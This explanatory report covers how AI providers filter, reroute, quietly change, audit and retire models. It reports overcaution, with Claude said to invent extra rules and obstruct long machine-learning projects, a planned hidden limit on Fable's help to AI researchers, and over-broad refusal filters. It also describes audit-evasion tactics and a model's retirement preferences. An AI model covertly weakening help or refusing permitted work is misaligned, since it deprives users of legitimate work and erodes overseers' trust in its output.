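Anthropic said at launch that the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share varied widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported results from independent testers, whose questions included far more science than ordinary conversations do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, found that Opus answered about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the share was about 35%. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly all its questions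 on biology and cybersecurity.

A refusal can matter a lot to someone in those fields. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, but 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The fallback therefore preserved much of the model's usefulness, at least on exam questions that Opus could answer nearly as well. The fallback may work less well on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 23% of the tasks it completed alone and 18% of those where Opus stepped in, though some of that gap may reflect differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks.

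#### False alarms

Nearly every request that a filter like this stops is likely to be harmless, because so few people are trying to make a weapon. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches all the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 501, of which 500 would be harmless. Even if it flagged only one harmless request in 1,000, it would still stop about ten harmless requests for every dangerous one.

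A developer can reduce false alarms by moving the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, but the filter will then miss more of the dangerous ones. Setting the router's threshold involves the same kind of choice, but the filter's mistakes can be much more serious. Training a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but it takes time.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because refining the safeguards first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the new version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

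If the new classifier still catches what it should, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Most of the improvement was for people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology.

Here the wish to release quickly seems to have reduced access more than it reduced caution. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Programmers got the model sooner, while the broad safeguards mainly affected biologists. The US government still had Fable suspended because of a way around its hacking safeguards. The Tech Portal reported that when the model returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that it says stops the reported method in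 more than 99% of tests. Requests the classifier catches also go to Opus 4.8.

#### A filter that users couldn't see

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, described Anthropic's plan, set out in the system card, to identify requests from people developing frontier language models and limit Fable's effectiveness without notifying them. A researcher could have spent days following poor advice, believing it was the best Fable could do.

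After an outcry, Anthropic apologised on 11 June and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it must withstand people probing it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one had allowed the company "to ship quickly with very few false positives". Anthropic admitted that, in its hurry, it had chosen something worse for its users.

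Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's own documentation, gives him a good argument. It describes the filter as covering requests that could help develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic acknowledges there that harmless machine learning work can also trigger the filter. Protecting the public explains this filter less well than the biology and hacking filters, which it explains well.

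#### What users pay for a switched answer

When Opus answers, customers pay the Opus rate, which was half the Fable rate at Fable 5's launch. Whether they also pay for the refused request depends on the reason for the refusal. If a filter stops a request about hacking before Fable has written anything, the refused request is free. Anthropic charges for refusals over biology, the development of frontier models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says that charging discourages large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that false alarms are least common in these categories.

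A customer can pay more for a weaker model's answer than for Fable's own. Text is priced by the token, a short piece of a word or sentence. At launch, Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose a biologist sends 10,000 tokens of notes and gets a 1,000-token answer. Fable's answer would cost 15 cents. If the filter stops the request and a model at half the price answers it, the biologist pays 10 cents for the refused attempt and 7.5 cents for the answer, or 17.5 cents in total. If the same request were about hacking, the customer would pay only the 7.5 cents for the answer. These sums leave out discounts for text that the model has already processed.

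In the API, a refused request comes back without an answer unless the customer has set up a fallback to a weaker model. With a fallback, the response includes the name of the model that wrote it. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can skip Fable and go to the weaker model. This saves the customer from paying for repeated refusals, but one mistaken refusal can affect many answers.

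The fallback saves Anthropic little money at its customers' expense, because customers pay less for an Opus answer and nothing for some refusals. Subscribers also go through the same filters as everyone else. Both facts make safety a more likely main reason for the fallback than cost.

Anthropic has since extended the system to other models. When users send requests to Opus 5.5, Opus 5 answers some of those about biology and Opus 4.8 answers some of those about hacking, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The Claude model a user selects now answers most requests, but another model may answer those on certain subjects.

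### New versions under the same name

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. In August 2026, OpenAI was running two versions each of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Ordinary chats in ChatGPT used the new versions, while ChatGPT's Work section and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July versions. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them by month. Two colleagues comparing answers from "GPT-5.6 Sol" might have been using different models.

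Developers can make a smaller change by altering how long a model thinks. OpenAI made cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 and another small one on 3 February. The company says it adjusts these settings periodically to balance quality and speed. For the user, this has much the same effect as moving a router's threshold.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Answers became about 12% shorter on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health questions. But the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, Infobae reported. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users had in August.

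HealthBench uses realistic conversations and marking criteria written by doctors. According to OpenAI, the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication and whether an answer tells people when to seek care. Luna's scores fell on every version of HealthBench and on a separate mental health test.

| Test (higher is better) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
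| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The model's score fell most on the hardest questions, by about a sixth. The drop on the professional test is small and may mean little. The three-point drop in mental health is harder to attribute to chance. The new version's score has a standard error, a measure of random variation, of about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar, the drop is a little over twice what chance would typically produce.

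Shorter answers leave out some useful details, which could explain part of the decline in health scores, although OpenAI adjusts the main score for length. Brevity is a poor explanation for the factual errors, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to make them.

Less flattery would be a benefit, especially after the April 2025 update that encouraged users' worst impulses. But according to the AI news site Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results or sample conversations to show that the new Luna flatters less. Readers can therefore see how much accuracy the update lost, but can't judge how much it reduced flattery.

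Shorter answers also cost less to produce, and this update went to the users who bring in the least money. It applied to free users, Go subscribers and anyone using ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept GPT-6 Sol and got the new Luna only after reaching their message limit. OpenAI may have wanted to save compute, but it may also have only been improving the tone of the model that free users have. It published the worse results the same day, in an addendum to the system card. Without the addendum, users who suspected that Luna had become less reliable would have had to test the model themselves.

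## How outsiders check which model they are served

Users who test a model themselves usually do so after a run of bad answers. In spring 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become hasty and unreliable. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. Others pointed to falling benchmark scores. The researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the scores came from different sets of tasks, and that results on the overlapping tasks had changed little.

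Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a model has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random. A model that completes 80% of the tasks someone gives it has about a 12% chance of failing four or more out of any ten, even if the model has not changed. If a million people each try ten tasks, about 120,000 of them will have a run that bad. Some of them will complain online, while people who have an unusually good run rarely suspect an unannounced improvement.

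Users also give a model harder work as they come to trust it, so it fails more often. Their expectations rise too, and an answer that seemed impressive in January may look careless by June. A real fault would produce the same complaints, so complaints alone can't show whether the model has a fault.

### How a statistical test works

An auditor can ask the same questions of the service and of a trusted copy of the model, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then calculates how often a service running the claimed model would produce a difference at least that large.

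*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the version of the test that later researchers have built on. The test lines up two answers to the same question and counts the positions where they match. It does this for pairs of answers from a trusted copy of the model, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The difference score is the average for trusted pairs plus the average for service pairs, minus twice the average for mixed pairs. If all three averages are 12, the score is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the mixed average is only 10, the score is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4.

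To check whether a score of 4 is unusually high, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the score, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a score of 4 or more, the auditor flags the service.

The quality of such a test depends on its false alarm rate and its power. The false alarm rate is how often it flags a service running the advertised model, and power is how often it flags a service running a different one. Both matter because a test that never flags anything has no false alarms but misses every substituted model.

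The chance of detecting a substitution drops quickly if a provider replaces only some of the answers. If a service sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, about 20 of an auditor's 200 answers come from that model, and the auditor has to distinguish them from ordinary variation in the other 180. Suppose the auditor flags any service with at least eight odd answers, and the advertised model never produces any. If half of the cheaper model's answers look odd, the auditor catches the service almost 80% of the time. If only a quarter do, the auditor catches it about 13% of the time.

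### Companies that host open models

Researchers have mostly tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies host these models and charge for access, and an auditor can run a trusted copy for comparison.

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves. They asked each one to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times per snippet on average. The test had a median power of 77% against quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the text. It caught every swap to a different model except some between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

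They then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. The test flagged 11 of them. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as that original differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says none of the companies knew about the research before publication.

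Quantization, a watermark or a misconfigured setting could each cause a flag, so a flag doesn't prove that a company deceived its customers. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would alter the answers, so customers of the other seven had no way to know if there had been one.

#### How a provider can avoid detection

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection. Software that can tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing when one model was a quantized copy of the other. When a provider used a quantized copy for only 20% of its answers, the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged it about as rarely as it would flag an honest provider.

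A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. It can withhold the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which reveal much more than the text alone. Asking a model for its name does not help, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one. Even without such instructions, the models rarely gave their own size correctly. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a provider determined to cheat.

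But a test that treats every difference as fraud will wrongly flag honest providers that run the same model with different settings. Some make the model's word choices more random, penalise repetition or add their own standing instructions.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these differences from substitution, where a service secretly answers with another model. Their method uses a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Unusual settings tend to make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that still look very surprising. The auditor flags the service if that count is higher than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 combinations of settings.

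The researchers tried this on 26 services that they judged honest from the hosts' documentation and a short check of their settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. They then simulated cheating by replacing about 10% of the answers in batches of 200, using several substitutes and both short and long answers. In 13 of the 16 cases, the method detected the cheating at least 69% of the time. An adapted version of the test from *Model Equality Testing* detected no cheating in the main comparisons on short answers.

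In all three failures, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. The table shows how often the method detected each substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model.

| Substitute for 10% of answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
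| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests still didn't reveal the substitution in the last case. A provider is therefore more likely to avoid detection if it substitutes a closely related model, which may write in much the same way even if it is worse at difficult tasks.

Mei and colleagues also show that a test can easily flag a company that is serving the model it claims to serve. When they left repetition penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 27% on short answers.

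### Resellers

Customers who use a model through a reseller face a greater risk, since the reseller may send their requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of unofficial resellers, found that about 46% of the services failed a check of the model's identity (cited in Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*). One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model.

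With IRIS, Zhang and colleagues' own method, an auditor asks a service for random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. The auditor records a model's biases at a trusted source and looks for them in the reseller's answers. When 30% of the answers came from another model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models whose biases were different enough to tell apart. If the auditor had already recorded the substitute's biases, IRIS could also estimate the share of replaced answers to within four percentage points.

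The researchers also compared pairs of companies that offered the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these differences to quantization and low-level software, so even without fraud, companies can offer slightly different products under the same model name.

IRIS isn't designed to detect cuts in how long a model thinks. Zhang and colleagues reason that a reseller who charges by the amount of text gains nothing from such cuts. But a developer who sells subscriptions at a flat price saves money whenever a model thinks for less time, so the argument doesn't apply to that developer.

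### Why closed models are harder to check

These studies therefore reveal little about whether OpenAI or Anthropic secretly switches models in its own service. API-TAIL needs the model's weights, which both companies keep secret. IRIS needs a trusted source, and for Claude the natural source is Anthropic itself.

Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its own earlier ones. This can show that a model has changed, but only if someone saved enough answers before anyone suspected a change. The test works best with a fixed snapshot in the API. With an alias or a chat app, the developer may have announced an update or altered the standing instructions, and the test can't distinguish these changes from a secret switch to a cheaper model.

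Rare interventions are even harder to detect. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated its short-lived hidden limits on the model's help with AI development would have affected about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor sending ordinary questions would almost certainly have missed them.

That episode made later suspicions more believable. In November 2026, users accused Claude of obstructing long machine learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). He blamed part of the behavior on "overcaution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic said it had seen this in its own work too, which is some evidence that the behavior wasn't aimed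 at competitors, but outsiders have only the company's word for it.

Unconfirmed reports from June 2026 alleged that some sessions labelled GPT-5.5 were running GPT-5.6, which OpenAI didn't release to the public until July. If the reports were right, some users may have got a better model than the one named, but anyone comparing models or relying on consistent behaviour would have been misled.

### What Anthropic found when users complained

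Anthropic has twice published a detailed explanation after users complained that Claude had got worse. Both times there were real faults.

The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three bugs from August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later requests from the same user were likely to go to the same server, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the model overlook the most probable next word.

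Anthropic wrote that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". The details it gave mostly support this. The worst hour was on Sunday, 31 August, when programmers were probably using Claude less than on a weekday. But efficiency contributed indirectly, because the second and third bugs both involved shortcuts meant to speed up text generation. Anthropic replaced one of these shortcuts with a slower, exact method after finding the fault.

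The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. An outside audit would have had trouble detecting the problem too, at least early on, when 0.8% of requests were affected. A batch of 200 requests would then have contained one or two affected answers, compared with about 32 in the worst hour.

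The complaints of spring 2026 led to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again found three causes.

| Change to Claude Code | Purpose | Effect | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default thinking effort | Shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful | 26 March to 10 April |
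| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is accurate if "model" means only the weights, but the company had deliberately lowered the thinking effort, knowing from its own tests that results would be slightly worse. It told users in a message inside the program, and they could raise the setting again, though most didn't. Anthropic said it made the change because waits had become long enough to make the program look frozen, but cost may also have played a part, as with OpenAI's cuts to thinking time.

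Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though the faults lay in the software around the model. Users who suspected a secretly weakened model had misidentified the cause. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the explanation had come about seven weeks after the first change.

### What disclosure would settle the question

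The simplest improvement would be for providers to label every answer with the exact model version that wrote it. Cai and colleagues also want providers to disclose any quantization. Anthropic's API already identifies the model that answered after a fallback, but outsiders still have to trust the provider to label answers accurately.

Secure hardware could let customers verify the label. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area that the provider can't secretly alter, and issue a signed record of the software and weights in use. Customers could then compare a short code calculated from the weights with one the developer had published, without the developer having to reveal the weights. Outside evaluators could also publish the code of the version they had tested. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small Llama model, this protection reduced total text output by less than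 3% when 64 requests ran at once, although the first word of each answer took 16% longer to appear.

Developers would have to adopt such a system, either by choice or because the law required it, and it would have to work on all their hardware. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia.

A code for the weights alone would also miss much of what users complain about. It would have stayed the same throughout Claude Code's troubles in 2026, because Anthropic had changed only the settings, the instructions and the handling of old reasoning. A useful record would have to cover those too. Bugs could still go undetected, since secure hardware can prove which software ran but not that it was free of mistakes.

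## How models are retired and how much notice users get

Knowing which model version produced an answer helps someone repeat the work only while the developer still offers that version. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after releasing it, and OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December, 16 months after its release.

### Why developers retire models

A model needs chips reserved for it even when few people use it. Suppose each copy of a model needs eight chips to hold its weights, and the developer runs four copies in different places so that one breakdown doesn't interrupt the service. The model then occupies 32 chips, even if its remaining users send only enough requests to keep four busy. Each answer takes up eight times as much hardware as it would if all the chips were fully used.

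Every extra model also adds to staff's work in customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out. In an email to API customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice* (2026), OpenAI said it was retiring a set of older models to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model.

Developers mention computing capacity more often. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. It said it would "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back", which frees compute for its more capable models, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Under that rule, how long a model stays available depends on how quickly OpenAI releases its successors. Competition can therefore lead to earlier retirements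 by speeding up releases, even if no one decides to remove old models sooner. GPT-5.6 will have been in ChatGPT for 167 days, about a quarter as long as GPT-4o.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also describe their newer models as safer, which may be true but rarely explains when they retire the older ones. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods when safety requires it, yet it gave GPT-5's API customers the full six months. It would be unlikely to keep a model running that long if it thought the model was dangerous.

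### What disappears, and what happens to requests

OpenAI often removes a model from the ChatGPT menu long before it closes the API. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for 119 days, but will have been available in the API for 504 days when OpenAI shuts it down there in April 2027. OpenAI also scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT for 14 October 2026 but let API customers keep it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. API customers have to rewrite software when a model is shut down, and they pay for each request. ChatGPT subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use, so keeping an old model earns OpenAI nothing extra unless it stops them from cancelling.

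Customers who have fine-tuned a model on their own data lose that version when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model, and they may not be able to make another. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will no longer let existing customers start new training jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini will therefore lose the tool for making a replacement eight days before it loses the model.

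A developer can retire a model without deleting its weights, and other companies may keep offering it. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on its Bedrock platform, as does Google on one of its cloud services, so Anthropic advises customers of both to check which dates apply to them.

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, old conversations continue with a newer model, as do custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions). What happens in an API depends on the company that runs it. A request to a retired Claude model returns an error, which can take a customer's product offline but makes the cause obvious. Google's Gemini API often sends the request to a newer model instead. TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, warns that software then keeps working while its answers, speed and costs change.

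Google lists these switches in its release notes, but a customer who doesn't read the notes may take months to find out.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o piece by piece, and some versions are still in the API.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed it from ChatGPT without notice |
| 12 August 2025 | Finished restoring it for paying users |
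| November 2025 | Announced the end of chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias for the version in ChatGPT |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced the second removal from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT, 641 days after its release |
| 17 February 2026 | Removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended business and education customers' use of it in custom GPTs |
| 14 October 2026 | Announced the end of the remaining general-purpose versions in the API |
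| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of those versions |

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's warmth. It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved in those respects, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage can mislead, because most people could no longer choose the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Large companies and universities saw older models in the menu only if they had turned on access to them, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Business, Enterprise, and Edu users*. If one user in 20 pays, and the 0.1% is a share of all users, it amounts to 2% of paying users. A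 daily figure also leaves out many people who use a model once or twice a week. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

Still, 2% would be a small minority, and most subscribers evidently didn't go looking for GPT-4o. The figure is decent evidence that few people used the model every day by January, but OpenAI had taken it away from most users five months earlier, so the low use is poor evidence that they had moved on by choice.

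Scarce compute is a plausible reason for the February removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI kept older versions of the model in the API. OpenAI withdrew the newest version from general API use four days after the ChatGPT removal, so it could have reused that version's chips once the last custom GPTs switched models in April.

OpenAI could have spared API customers part of this loss by releasing a dated API model with the improvements in ChatGPT's version. According to Wu, it said in March 2025 that it planned to do this, but it never did.

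### What the developers promise

OpenAI promises the longest notice, Anthropic comes closest to promising a minimum lifetime, and Google promises the least.

| Developer | Notice before API retirement | Minimum lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews | None stated |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Usually a year, given as a tentative date |
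| Google (Gemini API) | Advance notice of unstated length | For some models, an earliest possible shutdown date |

OpenAI hasn't applied its six-month notice rule consistently. It gave three months' notice for the last general-purpose versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These don't look like specialised variants, and OpenAI didn't cite a safety or compliance problem or give any other reason for the shorter notice.

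The rule doesn't cover ChatGPT, where notice has varied much more. Subscribers got 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, an older reasoning model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it told paying users they could keep GPT-5.1 for three months, according to BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025). They got about a month for GPT-5.6.

Anthropic has not retired models earlier than it said it would. In early 2026, before it had announced any of these retirements, it listed Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 for retirement no sooner than 14 May, Opus 4.1 no sooner than 5 August and Sonnet 4.5 no sooner than 29 September. It retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and Sonnet 4.5 two months after its earliest date.

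Anthropic now gives customers little more than its minimum notice. It gave about six months' notice for the retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, including Claude Opus 3's. Every notice period in 2026 has been between 60 and 62 days. A small company with one product can probably test a replacement in that time, but a hospital or bank that has to approve each change to its software may struggle to.

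### How long models last

The table shows the number of days from release to retirement, or to the day requests start going to another model. Some of the dates are in the future.

| Model | Service | Period | Days | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI API | 7 August 2025 to 11 December 2026 | 491 | 183 days |
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | 12 November 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 119 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT | 9 July to 23 December 2026 | 167 | About a month |
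| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude API | 5 August 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude API | 29 September 2025 to 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini API | 17 June 2025 to 1 December 2026 | 532 | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini API | 19 May to 8 October 2026 | 142 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini API | 13 August to 8 October 2026 | 56 | Same day |
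| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini API | 13 October to 15 December 2026 | 63 | 14 days |

Google's recent models have been available for the shortest time. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August with an introductory price advertised as lasting until the end of December. On 8 October, it announced in its release notes that it was now sending requests for the model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same way that day, although Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* still promises the model to customers of its business platform until at least May 2027.

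Gemini 4 Argon was Google's most capable model when it came out in October. From 15 December, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. The two models cost the same per token, but Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens for thinking, so the same request may cost more and take longer.

Many customers may welcome these switches if the new model is better and no more expensive, because they get an upgrade without doing anything. But customers who wanted automatic upgrades could already have used an alias such as gemini-flash-latest. Some of those who named a particular version presumably did so to avoid unexpected changes.

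#### The end of Gemini 2.5

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lasted much longer, but customers had trouble working out when Google would shut the models down. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the earliest possible shutdown date for both. In July, Gemini 2.5 Flash began returning error messages that it was no longer available. Developers described applications going offline in a thread on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*. Access then came back, and one developer guessed that Google had switched off the wrong model.

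On 18 September, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already been using them, to keep enough capacity for everyone. It added that the models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later, on 2 November, and on 1 December it began sending requests for them to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

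Google kept to its earliest date for existing customers, who had the models for 46 days longer than it had guaranteed. It closed the models to new customers four weeks before that date. Developers who had planned ahead could have prepared for the wrong model, because in June Google was recommending Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the replacement for 2.5 Pro. Some software may have failed despite the automatic switch, because the newer models don't accept every setting and request format that Gemini 2.5 accepted.

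### Effects on research

Researchers need an old model for longer than most customers do, because others must be able to check their results. In March 2023, OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would close the API for Codex, an early model for writing code. Researchers had used Codex in roughly a hundred papers. After they protested, OpenAI kept it available to researchers.

Wu's study of the campaign to save GPT-4o will soon have the same problem. Wu collected 61,846 public posts and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, by the reasons people gave and by what they wanted OpenAI to do. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. After that, other researchers could still sort the posts by hand or with a newer model, but if they got different results, they couldn't rerun the original model to find out whether the cause was the instructions, the model or chance.

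Anthropic acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". Losing these comparisons matters a good deal for safety. Suppose researchers invent a better test of whether a model deceives its users, and the latest Claude model fails it 5% of the time. To learn whether Claude is getting more honest, they need to give the same test to earlier Claude models. If those are no longer available, they have only the results of older, cruder tests.

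An automatic switch to a replacement model can be worse for a study than an error. For example, a researcher might put 10,000 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, half before the switch on 1 December and half after. If the old model answers "yes" 60% of the time and its replacement 70%, the study will report 65%, which is wrong for both models. An error would have stopped the study halfway, but the first 5,000 answers would have been sound.

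Developers are also removing settings that researchers rely on. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Researchers often set it low so that a repeated question gets much the same answer. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. Anthropic introduced a version of its API in October that rejects the setting for every model, although earlier versions still allow it for older models. A study can therefore become harder to repeat even while the model it used is still available.

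### Ways to limit the damage

Longer notice mainly helps businesses, which need time to test a replacement. It also helps researchers finish work already under way, but most requests to check a published result come after the notice period ends. Six months' notice would cover few of these requests, and 60 days would cover hardly any. Longer notice also means the old model keeps using chips that the developer wants for something else.

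Dated snapshots stop a model from changing in the middle of a study and let researchers state exactly which version they used. Providing a snapshot costs little while the developer is already running that version, so it is hard to see a good reason for never releasing one of GPT-4o's final version. But researchers can use a snapshot only as long as the developer keeps serving it.

Continued access for researchers looks like the best compromise for checking old results. OpenAI says some API customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date, but few university departments could afford to reserve that much hardware. A cheaper arrangement is possible because researchers can usually wait for their answers. A developer could load an old model for a few hours each week, run the accumulated requests, and then free the chips for other work. This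 wouldn't help someone who wants to chat with the model every evening, or a company whose customers expect an immediate reply.

Releasing a model's weights would let anyone with enough hardware run it indefinitely because, as TecAdmin points out, nobody can retire an open model that runs on your own server. Users would also know for certain which version was answering. But the developer can't take the weights back. People can train the refusals out of an open model, and the developer can't fix faults in copies that others already hold. GPT-4o's tendency to flatter vulnerable users makes releasing its weights harder to justify than its modest abilities would suggest. Competitors could also study how the developer built the model, which gives companies a commercial reason to withhold the weights even where the safety risk is small.

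In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for the long term, though it has not made the weights public. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it, partly because it takes seriously the possibility that models have interests of their own. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for people moving to a new model.

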